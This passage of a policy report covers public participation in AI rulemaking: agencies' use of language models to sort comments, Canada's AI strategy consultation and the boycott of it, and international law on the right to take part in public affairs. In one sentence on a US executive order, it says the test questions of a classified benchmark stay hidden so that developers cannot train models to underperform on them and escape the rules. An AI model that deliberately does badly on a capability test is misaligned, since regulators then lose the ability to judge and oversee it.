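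Even honest use of AI could make comments more alike. Spangher and colleagues had several models comment on proposals in 558 proceedings and compared the results with people's comments. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a claim in a human comment. One model, GPT-5 mini, opposed a proposal in 5.1% of its claims, compared with 30.4% for people, and almost never used arguments from experience. The models date from 2025 or earlier and had no notes from a real commenter, so a person who supplied their own story and objections could get a much better letter.

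### When agencies use AI to read the answers

At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a tool that classifies whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments into categories. The IRS is considering a tool, but its lawyers are still checking whether it would be legal, according to CFO Brew's *IRS turn to AI to tackle deluge of public comments*.

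Language models find it easier to judge whether a comment supports a proposal than to identify its theme. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a proposal about which foods shops must stock if they accept federal food benefits. Checked against 150 comments that people had labelled, the models were right about support or opposition 91% to 96% of the time. When they assigned each comment to one of 17 themes drawn up by experts, their accuracy ranged from 41% to 70%. An agency that chose the model most accurate on support and opposition would have picked Mistral's, which was the least accurate on themes.

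Without the experts' list, all four models agreed on the theme of only 1.4% of comments. Much of this disagreement was between reasonable readings. For example, a convenience store worker complained that fixed stock requirements would leave fresh food to spoil, which some models filed under the burden on small shops and others under wasted inventory. The choice still matters, because a minister who reads that 300 people were worried about waste gets a different impression from one who reads that they were worried about small businesses.

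Najera and colleagues suggest that staff should read the comments that models disagree on. This is sensible, but it may not save much time. Even with the experts' list, the models fully agreed on just 30% of comments, so staff would still have to read the other 70%. The study covered only one proposal, and newer models or a less repetitive set of comments could give different results.

Filtering can do more damage than sorting, because nobody reads what the filter removes. Two groups used AI to analyze the same Action Plan comments and described the public very differently. IFP judged over 90% of the individual submissions to be very short, negative and without substance. Carvão and colleagues used an AI model to discard unserious, off-topic or overly vague comments, and it removed 485 of 10,068. They kept hundreds of submissions that made no detailed recommendation but objected strongly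 to AI companies' use of creative work. An official who received only a list of policy recommendations could have missed the most common complaint in the consultation.

Agencies could reduce these risks by publishing their instructions to the model and linking each summarised point to the original comments. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that they also disclose how much weight they give each kind of comment, including form letters.

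### How to test for influence

A test of influence begins by comparing the draft rule with the final rule. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) used plagiarism software to measure how much of each comment's language appeared in the final rule. This method is quick, but it misses cases where an agency accepts an idea and rewords it, and it can overstate influence when the comment and the rule quote the same statute.

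Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* instead compares proposed and final rules obligation by obligation. The survival rate depends heavily on how the researcher matches proposed obligations to final ones. Leahey puts it at one-third, while Spangher and colleagues, who borrowed some of Leahey's instructions for extracting obligations, got 57%.

The next step is to code each request as adopted, partly adopted or rejected. Suppose a regulator publishes a draft rule on reporting AI incidents and receives 40 distinct requests, half from developers and half from civil society groups.

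| Invented figures | Developers | Civil society groups |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifications adopted | 9 of 12 (75%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Changes of substance adopted | 2 of 8 (25%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| All requests adopted | 11 of 20 (55%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

Developers and civil society did equally well within each kind of request. Developers' 20-point overall advantage comes entirely from asking for more clarifications, which regulators grant more readily. This doesn't prove that the two groups had equal influence. If one of the developers' two substantive successes exempted most models from the rule, it would outweigh all four changes that civil society won. And if the regulator's internal papers show that it had planned the exemption before the consultation opened, the developers' comments may not have influenced it, though their earlier meetings might have.

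Comparing drafts shows what changed, but explaining why requires other evidence. For example, discrimination was removed from the list of mandatory risks in the EU's code for general-purpose models after two companies asked for this, but the drafts don't show the reason.

Published reasons help to fill that gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) appeared online as a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 submissions, and explains in its final version how it incorporated them. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the submissions. The report summarises them without naming who said what, to respect respondents' privacy, so readers can see that comments changed the report but not whose.

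## Whose voices are missing, and what has been tried to include them?

Comparing comments with the final rule shows only what happened to the views people sent in. Many people with a stake in AI rules never send anything, and the responses from others can't show why. Better evidence comes from asking groups why they stayed away, and from a Canadian consultation that many organisations publicly refused to join.

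### What keeps people out

People can't take part in a consultation they haven't heard about, and the US request about open model weights was easy to miss for anyone outside Washington policy circles. But plenty of groups that know about AI policy still don't take part. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society organisations, surveyed groups mostly in the Global South. According to its *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, 17% of respondents were trying to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated, while about a third wanted to but were not.

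Technical language was one reason. A Ugandan organisation told CIVICUS that it lacked the expertise in AI policy to advocate effectively, and a Tanzanian one couldn't analyse AI surveillance well enough to plan a campaign. Secrecy made this worse, since a group can hardly describe how a system affects its members if it doesn't know the system is in use. Among respondents, 45% named a lack of transparency about when and how AI systems are used as an obstacle.

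Short deadlines strained small organisations in Canada, as they had during the drafting of the EU's code. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the Canadian law professor Teresa Scassa writes that small businesses and people with full workloads at home or at work also struggle to respond within a month.

Even with a generous deadline, someone has to pay for the staff time needed to respond. Disha Verma, who works on technology policy in India, told CIVICUS that funders readily support work on guardrails or safety institutes but drop people who ask whether policing or welfare needs AI at all. If she's right, officials will hear much more about how to regulate AI than about whether to use it.

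Online-only forms exclude people with poor connections. A South Sudanese respondent said limited connectivity was one reason local groups miss AI policy discussions, and others mentioned the price of mobile data. Rich countries have a milder version of the problem. Canada took responses through a web survey or by email, and respondents pointed to gaps in rural connectivity.

Documents can be inaccessible because of their language or format. An organisation in Jordan that wants to represent Arab views in global debates cited linguistic barriers. There is less direct evidence about disabled people's access to AI consultations. Canada offers its summary of responses in Braille and large print on request, but this comes too late to help people respond.

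Some groups are afraid to speak. One anonymous respondent told CIVICUS that organisations may fear intimidation or losing their legal registration if they criticise government surveillance. A respondent working in Afghanistan avoided AI advocacy partly for security reasons. Allowing anonymous responses protects individuals, but it protects an organisation less if its complaint describes a case only it could know about. Anonymity also makes fake responses harder to detect.

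Finally, rules made in one country can affect people in another. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, so a Nigerian organisation has little influence over the rules those developers follow at home. It can often email a response to a foreign consultation, but the officials who read it don't answer to Nigerian voters. International meetings are an alternative, but CIVICUS found that travel costs, visa rules and the dominance of English kept people away. One Nigerian group complained of having to adapt to "systems we had no say in shaping".

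### Canada's 30-day sprint

In 2022 Canada's government introduced a bill to regulate AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and later advertised more than 300 consultation meetings on it. Of those, 216 were with businesses and nine with civil society, according to ICLMG's *People's Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a submission by a coalition of Canadian civil liberties organisations. All the meetings were private and took place after the bill had reached Parliament. The bill died in early 2025.

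Canada's new minister for AI, Evan Solomon, wanted to stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". In September 2025 he appointed a task force to help prepare a national AI strategy, and the government held a public consultation, which it called a "sprint", from October 1 to 31. The strategy was to cover AI generally, including the safety of advanced models and support for Canadian companies building them. Three of the consultation's 26 questions were about safety and public trust, according to CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026). Most of the others were about research, adoption, investment and growth.

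None of the 27 original members of the task force was Black. Gideon Christian, a law professor who studies racial bias in AI, described in Policy Options (2025) how he and 59 others protested to the prime minister and Solomon on October 15. The government then added one Black member, a university student. Christian thought this was reactive, since the government could have appointed Black experts. He made no submission because he didn't want to lend the task force legitimacy.

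Others objected to the balance of interests. According to Future of Good's *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*, the task force included the Canadian Union of Public Employees and the First Nations Technology Council, but the non-profit leaders behind that proposal still considered it dominated by industry. In a letter to Solomon, the union itself asked for more unions and a much wider range of civil society groups (CUPE, 2025).

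The broadest protest was an open letter, reproduced in BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*. Its signatories included Amnesty International's Canadian sections, women's shelters, disability organisations and many academics. They asked the government to extend the deadline to February 2, 2026, make the task force more representative, and rewrite a survey they considered leading. They called the exercise a "pseudo-consultation" and refused to take part.

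The government kept the deadline. More than 11,300 people and organisations responded, a record for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department responsible. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) gives some idea of who they were, though most left the demographic questions blank.

| What respondents disclosed | Number who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
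| Age | 3,146 | 120 (about 4%) were under 25 |
| Sector | 1,860 | 35% worked in IT, technology or cybersecurity |
| Organisation's location | 3,132 | 39% were in Ontario, 7.6% in Quebec and 0.06% in the Northwest Territories |

Quebec has more than a fifth of Canada's population, so it was badly under-represented among those who gave a location. Nunavut, the mostly Inuit territory in the far north, isn't on the list, but people there may have responded, because the published percentages add up to only about 87%. ISED's overview has no breakdown by race, disability, income or Indigenous identity, so readers can't use it to check the critics' main complaint.

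ISED used four AI models to sort the answers, had people check the results, and published the summary in February 2026. It also released the raw responses and the task force's reports, which Scassa thinks should become standard practice. Outsiders began analysing the data immediately. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, found words about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Keyword counts, like topic modelling, don't show which side a respondent took, but ISED's summary gave no counts for any theme. Scassa also reports that Michael Geist, another law professor, ran the task force reports through two other models and concluded that ISED had played down disagreements.

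### The People's Consultation

The groups behind the open letter launched their own People's Consultation on AI on January 21, 2026. People could send anything from notes of a neighbourhood discussion to an expert analysis, according to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI*. The organisers supplied background reading, optional questions for different levels of knowledge, and a guide to running a local session. They extended the deadline from March 15 to March 23, which gave people about two months to respond.

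The People's Consultation on AI received 65 submissions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted mandatory equality and human rights assessments for AI in the public sector, and openness about its use in immigration, policing and national security. A group of Vancouver parents objected that public debate treats AI in schools as inevitable. Several submissions discussed the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Before the shooting, OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account over violent activity without telling the police. A frontier AI rule could specify when a developer must report a dangerous user.

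Sixty-five submissions is far fewer than 11,300, though one submission might represent a national coalition or a roomful of people. The open call also had some of the same weaknesses as the official one. Carson (2026), who was about to run one of the local sessions, acknowledges in the case study *People's Consultation on AI* that open processes like this can struggle to be representative and to influence policy. ICLMG took part but insisted that the exercise couldn't replace a proper government consultation, because only the government has the resources and responsibility to seek out the communities most affected.

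On March 30 the organisers emailed everything to the prime minister, Solomon and several parliamentary committees, and asked for an acknowledgement. Marita (2026), whose group had contributed, forwarded the email to her fellow participants. No public reply is known. The timing was poor because Solomon had planned to publish the strategy by the end of 2025 and was calling it "ready to go" by the spring.

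### What the government did with the answers

The government published ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) in June. In his introduction, Solomon credits the 11,000 submissions, the task force and meetings with Indigenous leaders, unions and environmental groups, and writes that the strategy "reflects their voices". The strategy doesn't mention the People's Consultation.

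Respondents to the official consultation got some of what they had asked for. Many wanted better public understanding of AI, certification of trustworthy products, and computing infrastructure under Canadian control. The strategy includes free AI training for everyone, a certification programme and a public supercomputer. Respondents had also called for risk-based regulation, penalties and strict liability laws. The government promised new privacy and online safety laws but has no plans for AI-specific regulation, as Geist pointed out in *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026) on the day the strategy was released. The government adopted the requests that would encourage people to use AI, which was its aim from the start, and mostly passed over those that would have imposed obligations on developers.

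The next consultation, ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), was better designed. It ran for two months, from July 23 to September 23, 2026, and asked about AI transparency, including how to track serious incidents and the activity of AI agents. ISED provided a discussion paper and an anonymous survey, and promised to report on the responses. These changes match several of the critics' complaints about the sprint, although the government hasn't said the complaints prompted them.

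Representation on advisory bodies didn't improve in the same way. In October 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence. Campaigners who mapped its members found no seat clearly set aside for civil society and, in the announcement, no dedicated representation for labour, disabled people or Indigenous peoples (AI by All's *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*). They asked for permanent seats and, for Indigenous peoples, a separate nation-to-nation process, because those peoples have their own legal rights.

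### Why a mirror of the population isn't enough

Choosing participants by lot solves some of these problems. People don't have to notice an announcement to be included, and the organisers can replace anyone who declines with someone similar. But even a sample that matches the population perfectly will contain very few members of a small group, however heavily a rule affects them.

Meta's 2025 forum on AI agents shows how few. Its 503 participants talked in groups of eight to ten, so there were at least 50 groups. Suppose 1% of the population has a disability that makes a certain kind of AI agent dangerous to use. A perfect sample would include about five such people:

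503 × 0.01 ≈ 5

Even if each of the five sat in a different group, about nine in ten groups would not hear from any of them.

The survey at the end would hardly register them either. If 60% of everyone else supports a rule that allows these agents, and all of the affected people oppose it, overall support is:

(0.99 × 60%) + (0.01 × 0%) = 59.4%

Unanimous opposition from the people in danger moved the result by 0.6 points, which is less than the sampling error of about four points in either direction for a survey of 503 people. Someone who read only the headline figure would not know that anyone had a serious objection.

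Over-sampling means deliberately recruiting a larger proportion of people from a group than its share of the population. With 50 affected people among the 503, nearly every discussion could include one. When estimating national opinion, the organisers could then give each of their answers about a tenth of the usual weight so that the extra recruits didn't distort the result. This weighting would return the national figure to 59.4%, however, so the organisers would also need to report the group's answers separately. Someone who is the only affected person at a table may not want to explain a disability to eight strangers, which is a reason to let the group meet by itself first.

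### What has worked, as far as anyone knows

Over-sampling young people is already common. The European Commission's 2023 citizens' panel on virtual worlds had about 150 members chosen by lot, around a third of them aged 16 to 25. The panel issued joint recommendations, so it's hard to tell what the younger members changed.

Canada's GEN(Z)AI project gave young people their own forums. Between November 2025 and April 2026, it held forums on chatbots in Toronto, information integrity in Montréal, data privacy in Vancouver and age checks in Halifax, alongside an online dialogue. The *Report on the Online Participation complementing the GEN(Z)AI National Youth Forums* also has a section on subjects that deserved more attention, which is a useful check on organisers who choose the agenda. The federal sprint had heard from few people known to be under 25, so forums like these filled a gap. The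 national strategy promises safer chatbots and protection for children online, but Solomon doesn't list the forums among its sources.

Community-run sessions reached people whom the government had missed or put off. Twelve of the 65 submissions to the People's Consultation came from local sessions, which the organisers called micro-consultations. The AI Ethical Futures Lab's session produced proposals to tax companies that benefit from adopting AI and to treat AI as a shared public good, neither of which fits easily into a survey about commercialisation. But Marita, after browsing some of the submissions, thought many raised similar issues, so changing the format doesn't necessarily bring out different issues.

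Many people need translation to take part, but it isn't enough. Canada's federal government consults in both English and French, yet Quebec was still under-represented among respondents who gave a location. Quebecers may have been less likely to hear about the sprint, less interested in a federal strategy, or less willing to give their location, and translating the questionnaire wouldn't have fixed any of these.

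ECNL recommends paying participants for their time and expertise, providing plain-language materials and sign-language interpretation, and holding meetings in community spaces. Payment makes sense for people who would otherwise lose a day's wages, but its effect on AI consultations is unknown because organisers haven't compared paid and unpaid invitations. A government could test this cheaply by offering a fee to a random half of the people it invites and comparing who turns up.

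Reserved seats guarantee that someone from a community can attend, but little else. The student on Canada's task force was one of 28 members, each of whom reported on an assigned theme. A reserved seat is more useful if the community chooses who fills it and the body must record disagreement, so that a lone member can at least publish an objection.

### Participation washing

These remedies all assume that including people does them some good. *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and colleagues, 2020) questions this. It warns of "participation washing", in which an organisation uses the appearance of participation to make a project look legitimate without giving participants real influence. It adds that AI already depends on much participation that isn't recognised as such, including by people who label images or whose online activity becomes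 training data. Inviting people to a workshop doesn't make their relationship with AI developers fair, and the workshop may be more unpaid work.

*Power to the People?*, by Abeba Birhane, William Isaac and colleagues (2022), develops the second point. A developer can collect a community's knowledge, improve its product and keep the profit, while the community gets no say over how the product is used. One of the paper's counterexamples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that gathered recordings of its language for speech recognition and kept control of the data. Consultation on rules can be extractive in the same way. A disability organisation that spends two weeks explaining how a reporting rule would fail its members has given a regulator free expertise and may get nothing back.

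The signatories in Canada described the sprint as a way of "manufacturing consent" for decisions already taken. Their boycott kept their arguments out of the official data, and it didn't stop ISED from presenting the turnout as a sign of democratic engagement.

The argument for joining flawed consultations is that taking part can still influence policy. CIVICUS credits Brazilian civil society with successfully opposing a light-touch AI bill that industry favoured. A more comprehensive bill replaced it, but companies have since lobbied against that bill, and Brazil had not adopted it when CIVICUS was writing. In Canada, 60 signatures were apparently enough to change the task force's membership slightly. Groups that refuse every imperfect process may be absent for a long time while companies continue to attend.

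Both sides can point to real cases, but they predict different outcomes. If participation is mostly washing, officials will grant requests that suit their existing plans and refuse the rest. If imperfect inclusion works, officials will sometimes make a concession they had wanted to avoid, after hearing from people who would otherwise have been absent. Comparing each group's requests with the texts from before and after consultation would help show which is right. Testing the charge of extraction requires knowing how many hours people gave, whether anyone paid them, and who benefited from what they supplied.

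Canada's strategy fits the first prediction better, as far as the published record shows. The government favoured adoption over regulation both before and after consulting. The transparency consultation will be a fairer test, because ISED itself put incident tracking on the agenda. If groups outside industry asked for mandatory incident reports and a reluctant minister agreed to require them, that would be good evidence in favour of taking part.

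## What does the international right to take part in public affairs require?

The Canadian groups that boycotted the AI "sprint" believed their government owed them a proper consultation. To argue this in international law, they would probably start with Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which had 174 states parties in 2024 (Alston, 2024). They would then have to deal with a 1991 decision about Canada, which went against Mi'kmaq leaders who had asked for seats at a series of government conferences.

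### What Article 25 covers

Paragraph (a) of Article 25 gives every citizen the right to "take part in the conduct of public affairs, directly or through freely chosen representatives". Paragraph (b) protects the right to vote and stand in genuine periodic elections, and paragraph (c) protects equal access to jobs in the public service. States may not discriminate in any of these rights or place "unreasonable restrictions" on them.

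The right in Article 25 belongs only to citizens, whereas most rights in the Covenant belong to everyone in a state's territory. A Nigerian organisation that objects to an American AI rule has no claim against the United States under Article 25, and neither does a French engineer living in San Francisco. Chinese citizens can't rely on Article 25 either, because China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

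Governments can rely on the word "or" in paragraph (a) to argue that if citizens elect the legislators who pass an AI statute, they have taken part through representatives and need not be asked again. The obvious reply is that paragraph (b) already guarantees elections, so paragraph (a) would add very little if voting were enough.

The main guide to these words is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 25* (1996), an official interpretation by the independent experts who monitor the Covenant. Paragraph 5 defines "public affairs" very broadly, covering legislative, executive and administrative power, all aspects of public administration, and making and carrying out policy at every level from local to international. California's SB 53, South Korea's decree on compute thresholds and the US executive order of June 2026 would all qualify, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not,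 because a company doesn't exercise public power when it writes its own policy.

The same paragraph lets each country's constitution and laws set the means of participation, which lawyers call "modalities". These include elections, referendums, hearings and written comments. So the right covers almost everything a government does, but the government has wide freedom in how to honour it.

Under paragraph 6, citizens take part directly when they sit in a legislature, hold executive office, vote in a referendum, join a popular assembly with power over local matters, or serve on a body that represents citizens in consultation with government. Consultation appears nowhere else in the document. A state that has set up a way to participate directly may not discriminate over who can use it or restrict it unreasonably.

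Under paragraph 8, citizens also take part by exerting influence through public debate, dialogue with their representatives and organising themselves. Commenting on a draft AI rule fits better here than in paragraph 6, because a commenter tries to influence the decision but doesn't make it. But citizens can do everything in paragraph 8 even if the government never invites comments.

### The Mi'kmaq claim to a seat

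Canada's Constitution Act of 1982 recognised the existing rights of the country's Aboriginal peoples. It also committed the federal and provincial governments to hold a conference before amending the constitution on matters directly affecting those peoples. Normally only elected leaders attend constitutional conferences, but the prime minister also invited four national associations to represent about 600 Aboriginal groups at the several conferences on Aboriginal matters that followed. The main question was whether the constitution should include a general right to Aboriginal self-government. The participants never agreed, and no amendment reached the legislatures.

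The Mi'kmaq asked for their own seat, and the government refused. An earlier complaint about self-determination had failed because the complainant hadn't proved that he could act for the Mi'kmaq tribal society, according to the Indigenous Law Centre's *Documentary History of A.D. v. Canada, Communication No. 78/1980*. In January 1986, Grand Chief Donald Marshall and two other officers of the Mi'kmaq Grand Council submitted a new complaint, which the UN Human Rights Committee decided in *Marshall v. Canada* (1991). They first relied on the right of peoples to self-determination in Article 1, but the Committee doesn't hear claims under that article in its complaints procedure. They later added Article 25(a).

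Canada argued that elected representatives fulfil the right when they make decisions on citizens' behalf, and that Article 25 couldn't possibly require every citizen to be invited. The Mi'kmaq leaders hadn't asked for that. They objected that the government had chosen who would speak for them. They had never authorised the Assembly of First Nations, one of the four associations, to represent them. When the leaders submitted constitutional proposals at a hearing in 1987, the Assembly neither passed them on to the conferences nor adopted them.

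The Committee agreed with the Mi'kmaq that the conferences were part of the conduct of public affairs, but rejected the rest of the claim. It reasoned that Article 25(a) can't mean that each citizen may choose whether to take part directly or through representatives. Each country's legal and constitutional system has to provide the ways of taking part. In a democracy, elected representatives and lawfully appointed officials conduct public affairs, and their actions always affect large numbers of people, or some groups more than others. National law or policy often provides for public hearings or for consultation with the most interested groups. But Article 25(a) doesn't give a directly affected group, large or small, an "unconditional right to choose the modalities of participation".

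The Committee's decision is narrow. The Mi'kmaq leaders had asked for a seat, and the Committee held that affected groups can't insist on a particular form of participation. It didn't have to decide whether a government may make a major decision without hearing from anyone outside it, because Canada had invited four associations. The Committee also concluded, without explaining why, that Canada had not restricted participation unreasonably. If a government's choice of participants has to pass that test, some choices could presumably fail it, but the Committee gave no example.

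In *The Right to Public Participation*, a study for Denmark's national human rights institution, Jacobsen (2013) concludes from the Committee's decisions that there is no general right to consultation. She contrasts this with the UN Secretary-General's 2012 Human Rights Day message, which promised everyone a right to be heard and to shape the decisions affecting their community. The message would support campaigners who want permanent seats on Canada's new AI council, but *Marshall* would not.

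### The man who pulled up the maize

Fifteen years later, the Committee received a complaint much closer to AI policy. In April 2000, France's agriculture minister authorised the company Biogemma to grow genetically modified maize in an open field. The minister had consulted a specialist study group but not the public. In August 2001, demonstrators destroyed the crop. The courts convicted ten of them, including André Brun, who received a two-month suspended prison sentence and a €300 fine on appeal.

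In *André Brun v. France* (2006), a case before the UN Human Rights Committee, Brun argued that Article 25(a) contains a procedural duty, with rights to information, participation and a remedy. He complained that the authorities had told the public nothing about possible dangers and that the public had no means of influencing the decision. France answered that neither Article 25 nor General Comment 25 supports this reading. It added that Brun could have asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, to annul the minister's order.

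The Committee didn't decide whether the duty exists. It observed that citizens also take part through public debate, their elected representatives and associations, and that Brun had used all of these to oppose the crops. It concluded that he had not shown even an arguable violation and declared the claim inadmissible.

The broad view of participation in General Comment 25 thus helped the government. If campaigning counts as taking part, then almost anyone who brings a complaint has already taken part. The Canadian groups would face the same difficulty, because they published an open letter and ran their own People's Consultation. A complaint would be stronger if the government had kept an AI rule secret until it took effect, because there would have been no debate to join. The Committee didn't discuss Brun's point about missing information when it dealt with Article 25, so that point remains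 unanswered.

### What the Committee has done since

The Committee has been stricter with states that already have a formal channel for participation. In 2018 it found that Finland had violated Article 25 through a court's interpretation of who could join the electoral roll of the Sami Parliament, an elected Indigenous body (*Views Adopted by the Committee Under Article 5(4) of the Optional Protocol*, 2020). In 2019 it upheld a complaint about obstacles to holding referendums in Italy. Moeckli explains in *Beyond the Reach of the People* (2025) that states don't have to create citizens' initiatives, but must not restrict them unreasonably if they do. By analogy, a government needn't open a comment period on a frontier AI rule, but it would have trouble defending one open only to members of the ruling party.

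The Italian case also shows how governments can treat these findings. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported on a meeting where a deputy minister expressed hope of sending the UN "suitable arguments for wrapping up the procedure". States should consider the Committee's findings in good faith, but the findings aren't court judgments and the Committee can't enforce them. People can bring complaints only against states that have accepted the complaints procedure. Canada, France, Italy and South Korea have accepted it, while the United States, the United Kingdom, India and China have not.

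The Committee can still raise participation when it reviews a state's record. The Centre for Civil and Political Rights' *The Right to Participate in Public Affairs* examined 201 of these reviews from 2000 to 2019 and counted 402 references to the right. Women's participation came up most often, in about a third of the reviews. The centre sorted the references into 16 themes, including campaign finance, electoral violence and corruption, but had no theme for consultation on laws or policies. Some remarks on consultation may be filed under other themes, such as the participation of minorities, but the Committee doesn't seem to have pressed governments much on consultation.

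The Committee has asked for more when a country rewrites its constitution. According to the Carter Center's *Strengthening International Law to Support Democratic Governance*, states must give citizens an effective opportunity to take part in constitution-making, and the Committee expects the process to be transparent and inclusive. Even then, states don't have to hold a referendum or use any other specific form of participation.

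### The 2018 guidelines

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) has been much more specific about what good participation involves. Its *Draft guidelines for States* (2018) drew on five regional consultations and submissions from 65 organisations and other contributors. The guidelines cover every stage of a decision and apply to anyone it affects, not only to citizens. The table compares some of the recommendations with recent events in AI policy. Because the guidelines address states, they are only a benchmark for the EU.

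| Stage | Recommendation | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Let people help set the agenda | The White House asked what its AI Action Plan should contain, but the president had already fixed the main goal |
| Before | Explain the options and their likely effects, with a summary for non-specialists | Australia published a discussion paper; Colombia didn't attach its draft roadmap to the call for comments |
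| During | Start while all options are open, before making commitments to companies or other states | The president signed the September 2026 accord with AI companies before announcing a task force to hear from others |
| During | Don't let most of the comment period fall in a holiday | Comments on the EU code's second draft were open from December 19 to January 15 |
| During | Publish revised drafts as soon as they are available | The EU code's chairs worked in private between the third draft and the final text |
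| After | Report what the authority accepted and rejected, and why | The UK replied in detail to comments on its AI white paper; the White House published no reply on the Action Plan |

The guidelines also recommend that, after a decision, officials publish progress reports and let people help monitor how the rule works. For frontier AI, this might mean reporting how many incidents developers have disclosed under a new law and asking outsiders whether the reporting threshold is right.

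The guidelines come close to a duty to consult on one point. Under them, states should ensure that people participate equally in designing any law or policy that affects them, and should provide effective remedies if states violate this right. But the human rights office writes "should" throughout, and acknowledges that it can't recommend one set of methods for all contexts.

Governments deliberately kept this advice non-binding. The UN Human Rights Council's resolution *Equal participation in political and public affairs* (2018) presents the guidelines as "a set of orientations" and encourages others to give them due consideration. The Council's 47 member governments adopted the resolution without a vote, so none formally opposed it, but none promised to follow the guidelines either. A judge could cite the guidelines as evidence of what meaningful participation looks like, but the duty itself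 would have to come from another source.

### Similar rights in regional treaties

Three regional human rights treaties also protect political participation, in noticeably different terms.

| Provision | Who benefits | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| American Convention, Article 23 | Every citizen | Taking part in public affairs, in nearly the same words as the Covenant |
| African Charter, Article 13 | Every citizen | Participating freely in government, directly or through representatives, "in accordance with the provisions of the law" |
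| European Convention, Protocol 1, Article 3 | Voters and candidates | Free elections to the legislature |

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has given the broadest interpretation of the right to take part in public affairs. In a 2017 advisory opinion on the environment, it concluded that Article 23 of the American Convention obliges states to let people participate in decisions and policies that could affect the environment, and to give them the relevant information first. The UN committee has never gone that far, but the text it interprets is almost identical, so it can evidently be read the same way. However, an advisory opinion doesn't decide a dispute between parties, and this one rested partly on a large body of environmental law that has no equivalent for AI. The opinion would be easier to apply to a data centre permit than to a compute threshold. The United States and Canada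 aren't parties to the Convention in any case.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights has refused to let governments use national law to deprive Charter rights of their substance. This weighs against reading the African Charter's reference to "the provisions of the law" as permission for a government to define the right as it likes. Still, Article 13 doesn't mention consultation, and a government could argue, as Canada did, that citizens participate through their elected representatives.

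Protocol 1 to the European Convention is the narrowest, because it concerns elections and has no clause on public affairs. In a 2012 case under it, for example, the European Court of Human Rights allowed Italy to take the vote from people convicted of serious crimes, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *When is it permissible to limit the right to vote?*. A Berlin resident who wanted to complain about an AI rule would do better to rely on Article 25 of the Covenant, which every Council of Europe member has ratified.

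The Council of Europe, the 46-state organisation behind the European Convention, also has guidelines on civil participation in political decisions, but they aren't legally binding. The guidelines refer to a protocol on the right to participate in the affairs of a local authority. That protocol binds the states that join it, but it's of little use here because local authorities don't write frontier AI rules.

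### Information, equality and science

People can't comment usefully on a rule without knowing what it says, so the right to information may help them more than Article 25 does. Article 19 of the Covenant protects the freedom to seek and receive information. In 2011, as Jacobsen describes, a majority of the Human Rights Committee decided that this freedom covers information held by the state, and that people needn't prove a personal interest to get it. In a general comment the same year, the Committee also advised governments to publish information of public interest without waiting for requests, give reasons for refusing a request, and provide an appeal.

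Governments may withhold information to protect national security, among other reasons, if a law permits it and the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The US government could easily justify hiding the test questions in the June 2026 executive order's classified benchmark, since developers could train models to do badly on them and escape the rules. It would be harder to justify hiding what kinds of capability count, or roughly how capable a model must be before the order covers it. No American could file a complaint with the Committee on this ground, but the Committee could raise the issue in its next review of the United States.

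Freedom of expression, assembly and association protect people who haven't been invited to comment, and non-citizens have these freedoms too. A report published by the UN Human Rights Council (2025) describes assembly and association as implicit in the right to take part in government. An organisation that a government threatened to deregister for criticising its AI surveillance would have a much stronger claim under these freedoms than one that missed a comment deadline.

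Article 26 of the Covenant bans discrimination in anything the state regulates, which would include a public consultation. Officials therefore cannot reject comments because of the sender's race or religion, but they probably don't have to pay participants or translate every document. General Comment 25 calls for positive measures against language barriers, illiteracy and poverty, but only where these keep people from voting. The 2018 guidelines extend the idea to consultation by recommending Braille, plain-language and minority-language versions. Indigenous peoples, disabled people and children have further rights.

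The right to share in scientific progress comes from another treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. China has ratified this treaty but not the Covenant that contains Article 25, and the United States has done the reverse. The right covers benefits, such as access to an AI system that diagnoses disease, but in 2020 the committee that monitors the treaty also advised states to make science and technology policy through participatory and transparent processes as far as possible. This advice is probably the closest any UN treaty body has come to recommending public consultation on a field like frontier AI.

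Jacobsen found similar advice in this committee's earlier general comments on housing, water, food, health and social security. She is sceptical about the broadest versions, such as the committee's call for the population to participate in political decisions about health. "The population" is everyone, and she doesn't see how so large a group could have influence beyond the normal representative channels. A rule on catastrophic risk from AI raises the same problem because it also concerns everyone.

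The committee is more specific about authors. It interprets their right to benefit from their work as requiring states to consult them, or their representatives, before any significant decision that affects that right. Writers and musicians who object to AI training on their work could therefore cite this UN interpretation to argue that they should be consulted. It would help them in Britain or France but not in the United States, which hasn't ratified this treaty.

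### Applying these norms to frontier AI

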